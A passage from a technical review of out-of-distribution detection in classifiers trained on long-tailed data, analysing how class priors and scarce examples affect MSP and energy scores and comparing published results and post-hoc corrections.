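Wang and colleagues' figure is an average over six sets of unknown images, measured with an ordinary ResNet-18. The second figure comes from a ResNet-50 tested with CIFAR-100 as the only unknown set. The third comes from a network that corrects for the class priors, tested on unknown images of digits, textures, scenes and objects. That network classified 84.1% of the known test images correctly, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary ResNet-18, and more accurate classifiers tend to give MSP an advantage.

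Comparing results from different studies would also give the wrong loss. Wang and colleagues measured a balanced baseline of 85.9%. Subtracting PC-ERM's 81.3% from that baseline gives a loss of 4.6 points, about a third of the loss in Wang and colleagues' own comparison. This difference would combine the effect of the long tail with the effects of the training method and the test images.

FPR95 is even less comparable, because Wang and colleagues use the reversed definition and Jiang and colleagues do not. Imbalance also has no common scale, because a tail index of 8 describes the shape of a curve, while an imbalance ratio of 100 compares only the largest and smallest classes.

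### Medical images

Medical datasets often have a long tail of rare diseases. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) trained networks on photographs of the retina (RFMiD), skin lesions (ISIC2019) and stained tissue from bowel cancers (NCT-CRC). The original collections contain common and rare conditions, but they reshaped each training set to an imbalance ratio of 50, so the long tail in these experiments is artificial. The training sets were small, from 846 retinal photographs to 15,555 tissue images.

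They compared several scores on their own network, which they had trained with everyday photographs as extra outlier images. The figures are averages over several kinds of unknown input, in per cent:

| Dataset | AUROC, "MSP" | AUROC, energy | FPR95, "MSP" | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFMiD (retina) | 90.87 | 88.13 | 21.47 | 24.66 |
| ISIC2019 (skin) | 85.16 | 83.01 | 31.34 | 34.05 |
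| NCT-CRC (bowel tissue) | 91.68 | 85.10 | 41.44 | 73.93 |

The softmax score does better than energy on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on bowel tissue. But it may not be the usual MSP. The paper's table labels it "MSP (Ours)", and the method's own detection score averages the probability of an extra "unknown" class with the probability from a separate detector trained on the outlier images. If the label refers to this score, the table compares energy with a purpose-built detector. In either case, the network was exposed to outliers during training, so the result has little relevance to ordinary classifiers.

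The averages also combine very easy and very hard cases. The method's own score had an AUROC of 99.9% or higher on everyday photographs for all three datasets. On conditions or tissue types left out of training, its AUROC was only 59.9% for retinas, 54.0% for skin and 69.2% for bowel tissue. The five other training methods did no better, scoring between 44.7% and 62.5%. These unfamiliar conditions are the unknown inputs that matter most to a clinic, and no method came close to detecting them reliably.

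The average also includes known images with artificial damage, such as blur or missing pixels. These images still belong to known classes, so flagging them is a different task from detecting unknown classes.

Anudeep and Sundaresan did not train balanced versions of their networks, so their results can't show how much the long tail reduced reliability, or whether MSP or energy was affected more. Shah's apple-leaf tests, in which the imbalance was natural but mild, have the same limitation.

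A balanced control is harder to build when the imbalance is natural, because the rarest class limits how large it can be. In the skin lesion dataset used by Mohseni and colleagues, the smallest of the seven known classes has 184 training images, so a balanced set can have at most 1,288 images. A set of the same size with the original proportions would contain only about nine images of that class.

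## Why are rare known classes mistaken for unknown inputs?

Long-tailed training lowers the scores of rare known classes in two ways. The classifier learns how common each class is, so it needs stronger evidence to predict a rare one. It also has few training examples of each rare class, so it recognises new examples less well. As a result, rare known inputs have scores closer to those of unknown inputs.

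### The class prior in the energy score

Suppose a classifier's softmax probabilities are exactly right for its training distribution. By Bayes' rule, its logits then have the form

f_y(x) = log p(x|y) + log π_y + c(x)

Here p(x|y) is the density of class y at x, which measures how common such an input is within the class, π_y is the class prior, and c(x) is the offset that softmax cancels. At a temperature of 1, the energy score is

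−E(x) = log Σ_y π_y p(x|y) + c(x) = log p_train(x) + c(x)

The sum is the density of the whole training mixture, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. If x is a typical member of class k and looks like no other class, one term dominates the sum:

−E(x) ≈ log π_k + log p(x|k) + c(x)

If two inputs are equally typical of their own classes and have the same offset, but one class is 100 times larger than the other, the input from the larger class scores higher by log 100, or about 4.6. In CIFAR-10-LT, each class has about 60% as many images as the one before, so the score drops by 0.51 with each step down the list of classes, and by 4.6 over the nine steps from airplane to truck.

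The known and unknown images in the energy paper's example had −E scores of 11.19 and 7.11, a gap of 4.1. Class size alone could separate two known images by more than that. This comparison is rough because it uses a single pair of images and a network trained on balanced classes. Energies can also vary far more than this among known images. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* shows two CIFAR-100 test images with −E scores of 32.49 and 14.08, although the network's top probability is at least 99.8% for both. A shift of 4.6 matters less on a network like that.

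The result also depends on c(x). If c(x) = −log p_train(x), the logits are log-probabilities, −E is zero for every input, and the difference between classes disappears. Ordinary training is unlikely to end there, because gradient descent with weight decay tends to keep the average logit near zero. That fixes the offset at

c(x) = −(1/K) Σ_y (log p(x|y) + log π_y)

The average of log π_y is the same for every input, so it can't cancel the difference between an airplane and a truck. If the evidence for each is equally strong and clear, the gap of 4.6 remains.

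The low score for trucks is in one sense correct, because trucks were rare in training. Narasimhan and colleagues' best possible rule flags an input when unknown inputs like it are common relative to known ones. If known inputs arrive in the training proportions, that rule flags trucks before airplanes because it then wrongly flags fewer known inputs. The low score becomes a problem when the classes are equally common in use, as in the usual test sets, or when a rare class matters as much as a common one.

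### The class prior in softmax confidence

MSP depends on the odds between classes, which are how many times better the image fits one class than another, multiplied by the ratio of their priors. If an image fits class A 100 times better than class B and the priors are equal, the odds are 100 to 1 and the probability of A is 99%. If B is 100 times more common than A, the odds are even and the probability is 50%, the lowest possible MSP with two classes. The image would then have to fit A 10,000 times better than B for the probability of A to reach 99%.

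The same calculation works for ten classes. The table below assumes an ideal classifier with an average logit of zero. The airplane and the truck each fit their own class 100 times better than any other, and the third image fits all ten classes equally well:

| Image | MSP, equal priors | MSP, CIFAR-10-LT priors | −E, equal priors | −E, CIFAR-10-LT priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 91.7% | 98.5% | 4.23 | 6.46 |
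| Truck | 91.7% | 28.8% | 4.23 | 3.09 |
| No evidence for any class | 10.0% | 40.3% | 2.30 | 3.21 |

On both scores, the truck ranks well above the uninformative image with equal priors but below it with CIFAR-10-LT priors. The gap in −E between airplane and truck is 3.4 here instead of 4.6, because the evidence is weak enough for the other classes to contribute to the sum.

Clear images of rare classes are much less likely to be mistaken for unknown inputs. If the truck fits its class a million times better than any other, its MSP is 99.98% even with CIFAR-10-LT priors, and its −E is 10.1, far above the uninformative image's 3.2. For an ideal classifier, the prior therefore causes this mistake mainly when an image of a rare class is already somewhat ambiguous.

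### Energy by class in trained networks

*Softmax is not Enough* states this argument as a theorem. According to the theorem, when a classifier is trained on classes of unequal size and tested on classes of equal size, test images from a class with more training images have a higher average −E than those from a similarly complex class with fewer. The proof splits the logit as above, then assumes that the average of log p(x|y) + c(x) is about the same for both classes.

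The theorem's conclusion depends on that assumption. In the proof, −log p_train(x) is one of the terms c(x) may contain. If it is the only term, the two averages differ by exactly enough to cancel the priors, and the conclusion is false. The theorem therefore describes networks whose offset does not compensate for the priors, and only measurements can show whether real networks are like that.

The paper's measurements support the conclusion. It plots −E for groups of CIFAR-100 classes in two networks. In the network trained on balanced data, the groups have similar scores. In the network trained with class sizes proportional to exp(−0.03j) for the j-th class, the rarer groups have lower scores. The largest class is only about 20 times the size of the smallest, so the priors alone should produce a difference of at most 3.0 between classes. The plots can't show how much of the observed difference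 comes from the priors, since poorly learned classes would also have low scores.

In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) plotted how much each class contributes to the sum inside the energy score, Σ exp(f_y). They describe a bias towards the common classes, which their training method, AdaptOD, is designed to reduce.

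They also tested common and rare classes separately against the same unknown images, which shows directly how unequal detection is. All three training methods in the table use extra outlier images. The first is the outlier-trained energy network that Wang and colleagues also tested, and COCL is one of the long-tailed methods in Peng and colleagues' comparison. The figures are averages over six sets of unknown images, in per cent:

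| Known data and training method | AUROC, common classes | AUROC, rare classes | FPR95, common classes | FPR95, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, energy | 95.88 | 83.45 | 23.06 | 58.61 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, COCL | 96.34 | 91.91 | 19.59 | 34.30 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, AdaptOD | 98.20 | 93.40 | 11.20 | 30.70 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, energy | 84.22 | 67.63 | 69.42 | 81.77 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, COCL | 87.73 | 74.85 | 66.01 | 77.01 |
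| CIFAR-100-LT, AdaptOD | 91.81 | 78.34 | 58.49 | 70.82 |

With the energy network on CIFAR-10-LT, a threshold that accepts 95% of common-class images also accepts 23% of unknown ones. To accept the same share of rare-class images, an engineer would have to loosen the threshold until it accepts 59% of unknown images.

The experiment has no balanced control, so some of the gap could reflect classes that are hard to recognise at any size.

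### The prior or too few examples?

One way to separate the two causes is to remove the prior from the logits and see how much of the problem remains. Logit adjustment does this during training by adding log π_y to each logit before computing the loss, so the network's own logits don't have to include that term. Ideally, they become log p(x|y) + c(x), as if the classes had been equally common.

Shin and Chung (2024), in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT with and without logit adjustment. They used photographed house numbers as the unknown images and reported results for the rarest third of the classes as well as for all ten. They also tried outlier exposure. The table gives the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the house numbers:

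| Training | Flagged, all classes | Flagged, rarest third | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rarest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.49 | 80.17 | 72.65 | 51.32 |
| Logit adjustment | 52.64 | 66.04 | 77.30 | 64.18 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.74 | 25.64 | 74.85 | 57.60 |
| Both | 17.92 | 28.45 | 75.32 | 57.93 |

With ordinary training, the detector flags 80% of images from the rarest third of classes as unknown. If that third means three of the ten classes, the average for the other seven is 53%, a gap of almost 27 points. With logit adjustment, which removes the class prior, the figures are 66% and 47%, a gap of 19 points. Removing the prior therefore closes a little over a quarter of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from having too few training examples of the rare classes.

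This split is rough because logit adjustment also changes the features the network learns, and because the comparison uses only one set of unknown images. Logit adjustment no longer helps once outlier exposure is in use, and the detector flags slightly more images from rare classes as unknown with both methods than with outlier exposure alone.

Ordinary networks also differ from the ideal classifier in how confident they are. Shin and Chung's ordinary network had a mean top probability of 93.5% on all known images, 87.0% on the unknown house numbers, and 90.2% on the rare classes, about halfway between the two. But it classified only 51% of the rare images correctly, so an ideal classifier would have had an average confidence of about 51% on them.

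A likely reason is that a large network can memorise its training set. Once it gives each of the 50 training trucks a probability near 100% of being a truck, the loss on them is close to zero, so further training on them does little to make the logits reflect the true class shares. The main problem is then that new trucks don't look enough like those 50.

### Rare classes and unknown images share features

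Wang and colleagues plotted the penultimate features of 100 test images from each class and of 100 unknown images. In a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10, the unknown images were well separated from all ten classes. After training on CIFAR-10-LT, the unknown images were still well separated from airplanes, automobiles and birds, but overlapped heavily with horses and ships.

The log π_y term can't explain this overlap, because it affects the logits, which the network computes after the features. The overlap suggests that the network never learned enough about horses and ships to distinguish them from unfamiliar objects. However, the evidence is only visual, and the size of the overlap wasn't measured. Both networks also used outlier exposure, so the plots may not describe ordinary classifiers.

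The last layer can add to the problem. A rare class can lose on each of the three factors that make up a logit:

- **Weight vector.** Each training image pulls its own class's weight vector towards its features and pushes the others away. In one pass through CIFAR-10-LT, 5,000 airplanes pull on the airplane vector, but only 50 trucks pull on the truck vector.
- **Feature length.** A network that has learned few patterns specific to trucks should respond weakly to a new truck, as it does to unfamiliar images.
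- **Angle.** If the patterns it does find in the truck also occur in automobiles, the feature vector will point partly towards the automobile weights.

Correcting the unequal lengths of the class weight vectors doesn't seem to be enough to prevent these errors. Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with τ-normalisation, which rescales each class's weight vector according to its length. Average AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT was 89.6%, compared with 89.9% without the rescaling. If unequal lengths were the main cause of the errors, AUROC should have risen.

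Outlier exposure can itself harm the rare classes. Shin and Chung show that each outlier image x′ contributes to the gradient for the weight vector of class y in proportion to p_y(x′) − 1/K. The known images of a common class outweigh this contribution, but a rare class may have almost no images to offset it. For example, Miao and colleagues train on batches of 128 known images and 256 outliers. With the proportions of CIFAR-10-LT, an average of about one truck image appears in every two batches, so the outliers largely determine how the truck weights change.

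This may explain why adding outlier exposure to logit adjustment lowered accuracy on the rarest third of classes from 64.2% to 57.9%, although it greatly improved detection.

How well a detector recognizes rare classes also depends on how it was trained. In Miao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-LT, the difference in AUROC between common and rare classes was 12.4 points with the energy network and 4.4 with COCL, both trained on the same imbalanced classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, where the smallest class has only five images, COCL reduced the difference much less, from 16.6 points to 12.9. Better training can apparently make up for much of the shortage of examples when a class has 50 images, but for less of it when a class has five.

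### What a single threshold hides

An engineer normally sets the threshold on held-out known images, which usually have the same class proportions as the training set. In CIFAR-10-LT, the four rarest classes (frog, horse, ship and truck) make up 504 of the 12,406 training images, or 4.1%. A detector could therefore reject every image in these four classes, along with 30% of the dogs, and still accept 95% of known inputs.

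If the ten classes turn out to be equally common in use, the same detector rejects at least 40% of known inputs, which the engineer could not have foreseen from the overall acceptance rate.

This is the worst case, in which every image of the four classes scores below every image of the other six. Real scores overlap, so the rejected 5% would include some airplanes and leave out some trucks. But the priors and the shortage of examples both tend to lower the four classes' scores relative to the other six.

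Checking each class separately would reveal the problem, but it requires enough held-out images of each class. A random sample of 1,000 images with CIFAR-10-LT proportions contains about four trucks. If the detector rejects two of them, the true rejection rate for trucks could still be far from 50%.

The standard benchmarks obscure the problem in a different way. Their known test images are balanced across classes, so the threshold has to be low enough to accept at least half of the trucks, which also lets more unknown images through. The low scores of rare classes then appear only as a higher FPR95.

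### Rare classes in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the subject of *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, has the same weakness. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To do this, it computes how badly the correct label fits each held-out image, for example as one minus that label's softmax probability, and sets a threshold that about 90% of these values don't exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label whose value is at or below the threshold.

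The 90% guarantee holds on average over all images, not for each class, and only if the held-out and new images come from the same distribution. On data with CIFAR-10-LT proportions, prediction sets that always omit the correct label for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, but always include it for the other classes, would still contain the correct label for 95.9% of images.

The paper says that prediction sets based on standard softmax scores leave out the correct label too often for minority classes, and that using energy should help. Its method multiplies each misfit score by a factor that grows with negative energy, −E. Images with a low −E get lower misfit scores, so more labels meet the threshold and the sets are larger. Images from rare classes tend to have a low −E, so their sets should include the correct label more often.

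The results don't show this. The paper tested several scores on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, with the held-out and test images also long-tailed. It reports overall coverage, the share of test images whose set contains the correct label, and macro-coverage, which averages the coverage of the 100 classes with equal weight. The table gives results for the steepest tail and a target of 90%. LAC is the simple score described above, and APS adds up the probabilities of the labels ranked above the one in question, plus a random part of that label's own:

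| Score | Version | Coverage | Macro-coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | Standard | 84% | 87% | 24.4 |
| LAC | With energy | 84% | 87% | 24.1 |
| LAC | Adjusted for class priors | 90% | 90% | 34.2 |
| APS | Standard | 85% | 88% | 25.6 |
| APS | With energy | 84% | 87% | 24.4 |
| APS | Adjusted for class priors | 95% | 93% | 48.5 |

For the standard scores, macro-coverage is equal to or higher than overall coverage at every degree of imbalance and every target that the paper tested. Macro-coverage gives rare classes more weight, so it would tend to be below overall coverage if rare classes had lower coverage than common ones. The energy version makes the sets slightly smaller but doesn't raise macro-coverage. Adjusting for the class priors does raise it, but makes the sets much larger.

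This doesn't prove that rare classes are well covered either. An average over 100 classes can hide a few with very low coverage, and the paper doesn't report coverage for the rare classes alone. Overall coverage was also only 84% or 85%, when it should have been about 90% if the held-out and test images came from the same distribution. The two sets may have differed, which would make the comparison between common and rare classes unreliable.

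The paper also calls its steepest tail severe, although the imbalance ratio is only about 20, compared with the usual 100.

With balanced held-out and test images, APS reached 90% coverage at every degree of imbalance, but its prediction sets grew from an average of 3.2 labels after balanced training to 30.4 after training with the steepest tail. The average was already 8.4 labels when the largest class was only 1.6 times the size of the smallest, so some of the increase probably comes from other differences between the networks.

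Setting a separate threshold for each class would extend the guarantee to rare classes, but this requires held-out images from every class. With the usual formula, a 90% guarantee requires at least nine images of a class, and a 95% guarantee requires at least 19. The sample of 1,000 images with CIFAR-10-LT proportions has only about four trucks, so either guarantee can hold for trucks only if every prediction set includes "truck".

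## Why are unknown inputs mistaken for common classes?

The class prior that lowers the scores of rare known images can also raise the scores of unknown ones. For example, when an image contains no evidence for any class, an ideal CIFAR-10-LT classifier predicts the class prior, so the image's MSP is 40.3% instead of the 10% that a uniform prior would give. Jiang and colleagues argue that we should expect a classifier to predict the class prior for any unknown input.

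### The argument from independence

Their argument uses two random variables: an unknown image, X_out, and the label of a known image, Y_in. They assume that the two are independent:

P(X_out, Y_in) = P(X_out) P(Y_in)

Dividing both sides by P(X_out) gives their theorem:

P(Y_in = y | X_out = x) = P(Y_in = y) = π_y

An unknown image carries no information about the known labels, so the best prediction for it is the class prior, which is uniform when all classes are equally common.

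Jiang and colleagues defend the assumption with three pairs of known and unknown images: sketches of cars with sketches of animals, photographs of cars with handwritten digits, and handwritten digits with small pictures of clothing. In the last pair, the known and unknown images depend on each other because they share a style. But the style is unrelated to which digit an image shows, so they still treat the clothing as independent of the digit labels.

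Maximum softmax probability (MSP) reaches its minimum only when all K class probabilities equal 1/K. According to the theorem, the probabilities for unknown inputs should instead match the class prior, which is uneven after long-tailed training, so these inputs score above the minimum.

### What happens to the floor

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10-LT gives an image the minimum score of 10% only if the evidence in the image exactly offsets the prior, which requires the image to fit "truck" 100 times better than "airplane". With equal priors, an ideal classifier would give the same image a 40% chance of being a truck. The detector therefore gives its lowest scores to images that lean towards rare classes.

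To score higher than an image with no information, an image from the known class "truck" has to fit that class about 167 times better than any other, while for an image from the class "airplane", any evidence in favour of its class is enough.

The effect shrinks as the number of classes grows. The largest class prior is 4.6% in CIFAR-100-LT and 1.1% in ImageNet-LT, so an uninformative image still gets a very low MSP score on both. Yet in Wang and colleagues' tests, MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-LT was only 53.8%, which the higher score of uninformative images can hardly explain.

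### Does a trained network predict the class prior?

The theorem follows from the assumption in one line, but to apply it to a network, Jiang and colleagues also equate the softmax output for any unknown image x with P(Y_in | X_out = x). Training instead fits the softmax output to the probability of a label given the image it belongs to, and doesn't constrain the output for unknown images. An unknown image and a known label drawn separately are independent whatever the network does.

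Real networks do not output the prior for every unknown image. Shin and Chung's ordinary CIFAR-10-LT network had a mean top probability of 87.0% on house numbers, more than twice the 40.3% that the theorem implies. If the softmax output did equal the prior, all unknown images would get the same ten probabilities, and a detector could simply flag that pattern.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, because Kang and colleagues found that predictions drift towards the best constant prediction, which for a long-tailed classifier would be the class prior. Their CIFAR-10 results can't show whether the drift is towards the prior or towards an even spread, because the two are the same on balanced data.

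In another of their experiments, they trained a network to predict the reward for naming each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (always 0). The average reward in training was −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to photographs of automobiles, the predicted rewards moved towards these averages. A network's outputs can therefore drift towards unequal constants, although this network predicted rewards rather than classes, and its training classes were balanced.

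The constant may also differ from the class prior. In a simplified two-class network, Kang and colleagues proved that the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the best constant if those examples have the same class proportions as the whole training set. In a long-tailed set, rare classes may well make up a larger share of those examples than of the whole set, which would make the constant less skewed than the prior.

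Some unfamiliar inputs don't cause this drift. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the average, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced COCL, reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10-LT. A network trained with outlier exposure separated two kinds of random pixel noise from known images with an AUROC of at least 97%, but its AUROC was only 43.8% on random blobs with sharp edges. Neither the noise nor the blobs show a known class, but the blobs presumably activate some of the features the network learned from real objects.

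### One prediction and the average of many

The theorem is easier to defend as a claim about the average prediction over many unknown images, but MSP depends on each prediction separately. Suppose a CIFAR-10-LT network receives 1,000 unknown images. If it predicts the class prior for every image, each has an MSP of 40.3%. If it classifies about 403 as airplanes, 242 as automobiles and so on down to four as trucks, each with 100% confidence, the average prediction is the same but every image has an MSP of 100%. Most clear known images would have a higher MSP than the unknown ones in the first case, but none would in the second.

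Known images also have an average prediction close to the class prior, because cross-entropy reaches its minimum with respect to the bias b_y only when the average of p_y over the training images equals π_y. Such an average is therefore not a sign of unknown inputs.

Even the average predictions seem to vary with the kind of unknown image. In the later paper on AdaptOD, Miao and colleagues plotted the energy of six sets of unknown images across the classes of CIFAR-100-LT and found clearly different distributions. If the theorem held for all six sets, their average predictions would be the same.

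### Resemblance to a known class

Independence is least plausible for near OOD inputs, because they resemble some known classes more than others. A picture of a wolf is evidence for "dog", and a picture of a bus is evidence for "automobile". Suppose each fits that class 20 times better than any other. An ideal classifier would give these top probabilities:

| Unknown image | MSP, equal priors | MSP, CIFAR-10-LT priors |
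|---|---|---|
| Bus, resembling an automobile | 69.0% | 86.4% |
| Wolf, resembling a dog | 69.0% | 39.2% |
| No resemblance to any class | 10.0% | 40.3% |

Neither the bus nor the wolf satisfies the independence assumption, but the class prior still affects both. It raises the bus's score and lowers the wolf's, so a threshold of 60% accepts only the bus. Unknown images can therefore pass as common classes even when the theorem does not apply.

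The example also shows that a long tail makes some unknown images easier to detect. The long tail's overall effect depends on how many unknown images resemble common classes, rare classes, or no class at all.

Jiang and colleagues' near OOD test on imbalanced CIFAR-10 gives the theorem mixed support. The test used a correction based on the theorem, which subtracts the class prior from the softmax probabilities. This lowered MSP's AUROC from 81.8% to 74.8% but improved FPR95 from 78.5% to 72.9%. The lower AUROC doesn't refute the theorem, because the subtraction also penalises known images of common classes.

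### Which classes absorb unknown images

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-10-LT: outlier exposure, the outlier-trained energy network, and Wang and colleagues' PASCL. They set each threshold to reject 95% of the unknown images, then recorded which class the network predicted for the 5% that passed. With all three detectors, the network tended to assign these images to common classes. The paper shows the counts only as bars, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

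By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that the predicted classes of correctly rejected unknown images were insensitive to class size. The average prediction probability for each class ranged from 0.11 to 0.16 for outlier exposure, 0.11 to 0.15 for PASCL and 0.25 to 0.39 for the energy network. These appear to be top probabilities, since the ten values for each method add up to more than 1. All are below the 0.403 that the class prior would give.

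We would expect this from the example of the bus and the wolf. Unknown images may resemble each class about equally often, but those that resemble a common class get higher scores and so are more likely to be accepted. The common classes then dominate among the accepted unknown images, even though they don't dominate among all unknown images.

However, all three networks had trained on extra outlier images using outlier exposure, which teaches a network to spread probability evenly across the classes for such images. Their low probabilities therefore can't show what an ordinary classifier would do.

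In the COCL paper, Miao and colleagues also measured the mean confidence with which a network assigned images from six unknown datasets to each known class. Confidence was highest for the common classes on both CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. This network, too, was unusual, because it had an extra output for unknown images and had been trained on outliers. The results again appear only as plots.

Neither paper includes a control model trained on balanced data, and the common classes in CIFAR-10-LT are always airplane, automobile and bird. Photographs of outdoor scenes often include open sky, so a model might mistake them for airplanes or birds even after balanced training. The similar pattern on CIFAR-100-LT, whose common classes cover more varied subjects, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Researchers could test this explanation by reversing the order of the class sizes,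 so that trucks become the largest class and airplanes the smallest.

Separate tests of the two groups showed that common classes are still easier than rare ones to separate from unknown images. Because both groups share one threshold, lowering it to keep more trucks also accepts unknown images that resemble airplanes.

### A single factor for both errors

Liu and colleagues propose a theorem, as part of a framework they call ImOOD, that covers both errors. Let i stand for "x belongs to a known class". The probability that x belongs to class y is then

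P(y|x) = p_y(x) P(i|x)

where p_y(x) is the softmax probability. They relate this to the probability that would apply if the classes were equally common:

P_bal(y|x) = γ_y(x) P(y|x) / π_y

Dividing by π_y removes the class prior, and γ_y(x) accounts for any other difference between the balanced and imbalanced cases. Adding up over the classes gives

P_bal(i|x) = β(x) P(i|x), with β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) p_y(x) / π_y

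If images within each class look the same in both cases, γ_y(x) is 1/K. On CIFAR-10-LT, a prediction of 100% "airplane" then gives β = 0.1/0.403, or about 0.25. A prediction of 100% "truck" gives 0.1/0.00403, or about 25. If the prediction equals the class prior, every ratio in the sum is 1, so β is 1.

If β is about 25 and a truck has a 50% chance of being known, multiplying the two gives 1,240%, which isn't a probability. The proof assumes that the overall density of inputs stays the same when the classes become balanced, but this can't be true if trucks become about 25 times as common.

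The factor is still useful if it multiplies the odds that x is known instead of the probability. By Bayes' rule, p_y(x)/π_y equals p(x|y)/p_train(x), where p_train is the density of known images in the training proportions. Averaging over the classes gives

β(x) = p_bal(x) / p_train(x)

where p_bal is their density when all classes are equally common. The density of unknown images doesn't change, so the odds of "known" against "unknown" change by exactly β. For images that start with even odds, the results are:

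| Softmax prediction | β | Chance of being known, training proportions | Chance of being known, equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% airplane | 0.25 | 50% | 20% |
| Equal to the class prior | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% for every class | 6.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 100% truck | 25 | 50% | 96% |

Whether β multiplies the probabilities or the odds also affects the ranking. Suppose a detector gives an image predicted as a truck a 5% chance of being known, and an image predicted as an airplane a 99.9% chance. Multiplying each probability by its β gives 1.24 for the truck image and 0.25 for the airplane image, so the image that is probably unknown ranks first. Multiplying the odds instead gives 1.3 and 248, which keeps the airplane image well ahead.

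### What the factor explains

β explains why one threshold treats predicted classes unequally. If a detector has learned the training proportions but the classes are equally common in use, its odds are four times too high for a confident "airplane" and 25 times too low for a confident "truck". It therefore accepts too many unknown images that look like airplanes and rejects too many real trucks. The error is larger for trucks, so by this measure the long tail does more to hide rare known images than to let unknown ones through.

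β does not explain why unknown images receive common-class predictions in the first place. Liu and colleagues take that tendency from Jiang and colleagues and use it as a premise. Nor can β separate a real airplane from an unknown image with the same softmax output, since both get the same factor. An unknown image that looks exactly like a truck gets the same 25-fold increase as a real one.

β has no effect on an image whose prediction equals the class prior, even though the image's MSP has risen from 10% to 40.3%. This is possible because MSP measures the strength of the top prediction, while β adjusts an estimate of whether the image is known.

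An even spread of probability across the classes gets a factor of 6.2, although it is the usual sign of an unknown input. In an ideal classifier trained on long-tailed data, an even spread means that the image contains evidence for the rare classes. But a network trained with outlier exposure has learned to produce an even spread for unknown images, so β would raise the scores of images the network should reject.

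The class prior also seems to explain little of the remaining error in such networks. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the output of an outlier-trained detector by β with a constant γ, AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT rose only from 90.06% to 90.34%. They multiplied the probability instead of the odds, which may have limited the gain.

Their own explanation is that γ isn't constant. When they let a network learn it, γ was higher for common classes than for rare ones, which makes β less extreme. They attribute the difference to the shortage of examples from rare classes, which leads the network to overestimate how typical those few examples are.

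## Can the scores be corrected without retraining?

Several corrections raise AUROC after long-tailed training without changing the classifier's weights. The gains range from less than one point to 17 points, and the largest come from a few networks trained on similar data.

Most of these corrections use the class prior, which an engineer can get by counting the training labels. If the labels aren't available, the network's average softmax output over the training images can replace it. Jiang and colleagues tested both versions of one of their corrections and got an average AUROC of 78.0% with the labels and 78.1% without them.

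The class prior is only part of the problem. When Shin and Chung removed it during training, the gap between the rarest classes and the others shrank by a little over a quarter. A correction that only removes the prior after training will probably not do much better.

### Two ways to use the class prior

Jiang and colleagues' theorem implies that a classifier should predict the class prior for an unknown input. If so, a good score should be lowest when the softmax output equals the prior. Their first correction achieves this by subtracting the prior inside the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

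S(x) = max_y (p_y(x) − π_y)

The probabilities and the priors both sum to 1, so if they differ, at least one class has a probability above its prior. The score is therefore zero only when the probabilities equal the priors. When all classes are equally common, subtracting the priors lowers every score by 1/K and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The second correction works with any score. It multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the angle between the softmax output and the prior, treated as two vectors:

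W(x) = 1 − cos(p(x), π) = 1 − Σ_y p_y(x) π_y / (‖p(x)‖ ‖π‖)

For CIFAR-10-LT, the length of the prior vector is 0.503. A prediction of 100% "airplane" has a cosine of 0.403/0.503 = 0.80, which gives a weight of 0.20. The table compares four softmax outputs:

| Softmax output | MSP | MSP minus prior | Cosine weight | MSP times weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% airplane | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
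| 100% truck | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Equal to the class prior | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% for every class | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Both corrections give the uninformative image the lowest score, as intended. But they also lower the score of a clear airplane image, although nothing about it suggests an unknown class. Suppose the classifier gives an unknown image a 50% chance of being a truck and spreads the rest in proportion to the prior. The image's reweighted MSP is 0.27, so the detector would accept it before an airplane that the classifier is certain about.

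Reweighting energy scores has a further complication, because adding the same constant to every logit can change how the reweighted scores rank images. Suppose one image has a −E of 12 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a −E of 8 and a weight of 0.8. Their reweighted scores are 6.0 and 6.4. Subtracting 6 from every logit of both images changes neither the probabilities nor the ordinary energy ranking, but the reweighted scores become 3.0 and 1.6, which reverses their order.

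It is also unclear which weight Jiang and colleagues used. In their plots, −E lies mostly between 10 and 25, so a weight between 0 and 1 should give positive scores, but the reweighted scores run from about −7 to 0. Their code may have multiplied by −cos instead of 1 − cos, which would penalise common classes even more.

### The results on long-tailed ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues tested the corrections on the ResNet-101 trained on their most imbalanced subset of ImageNet, the one with a tail index of 8. The figures are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, in per cent:

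| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.03 | 95.44 |
| MSP minus prior | 60.71 | 94.48 |
| MSP times cosine weight | 64.08 | 90.20 |
| MSP with both corrections | 61.91 | 93.58 |
| Energy | 59.93 | 95.30 |
| Energy times cosine weight | 73.02 | 78.75 |
| Cosine weight alone | 77.65 | 72.66 |

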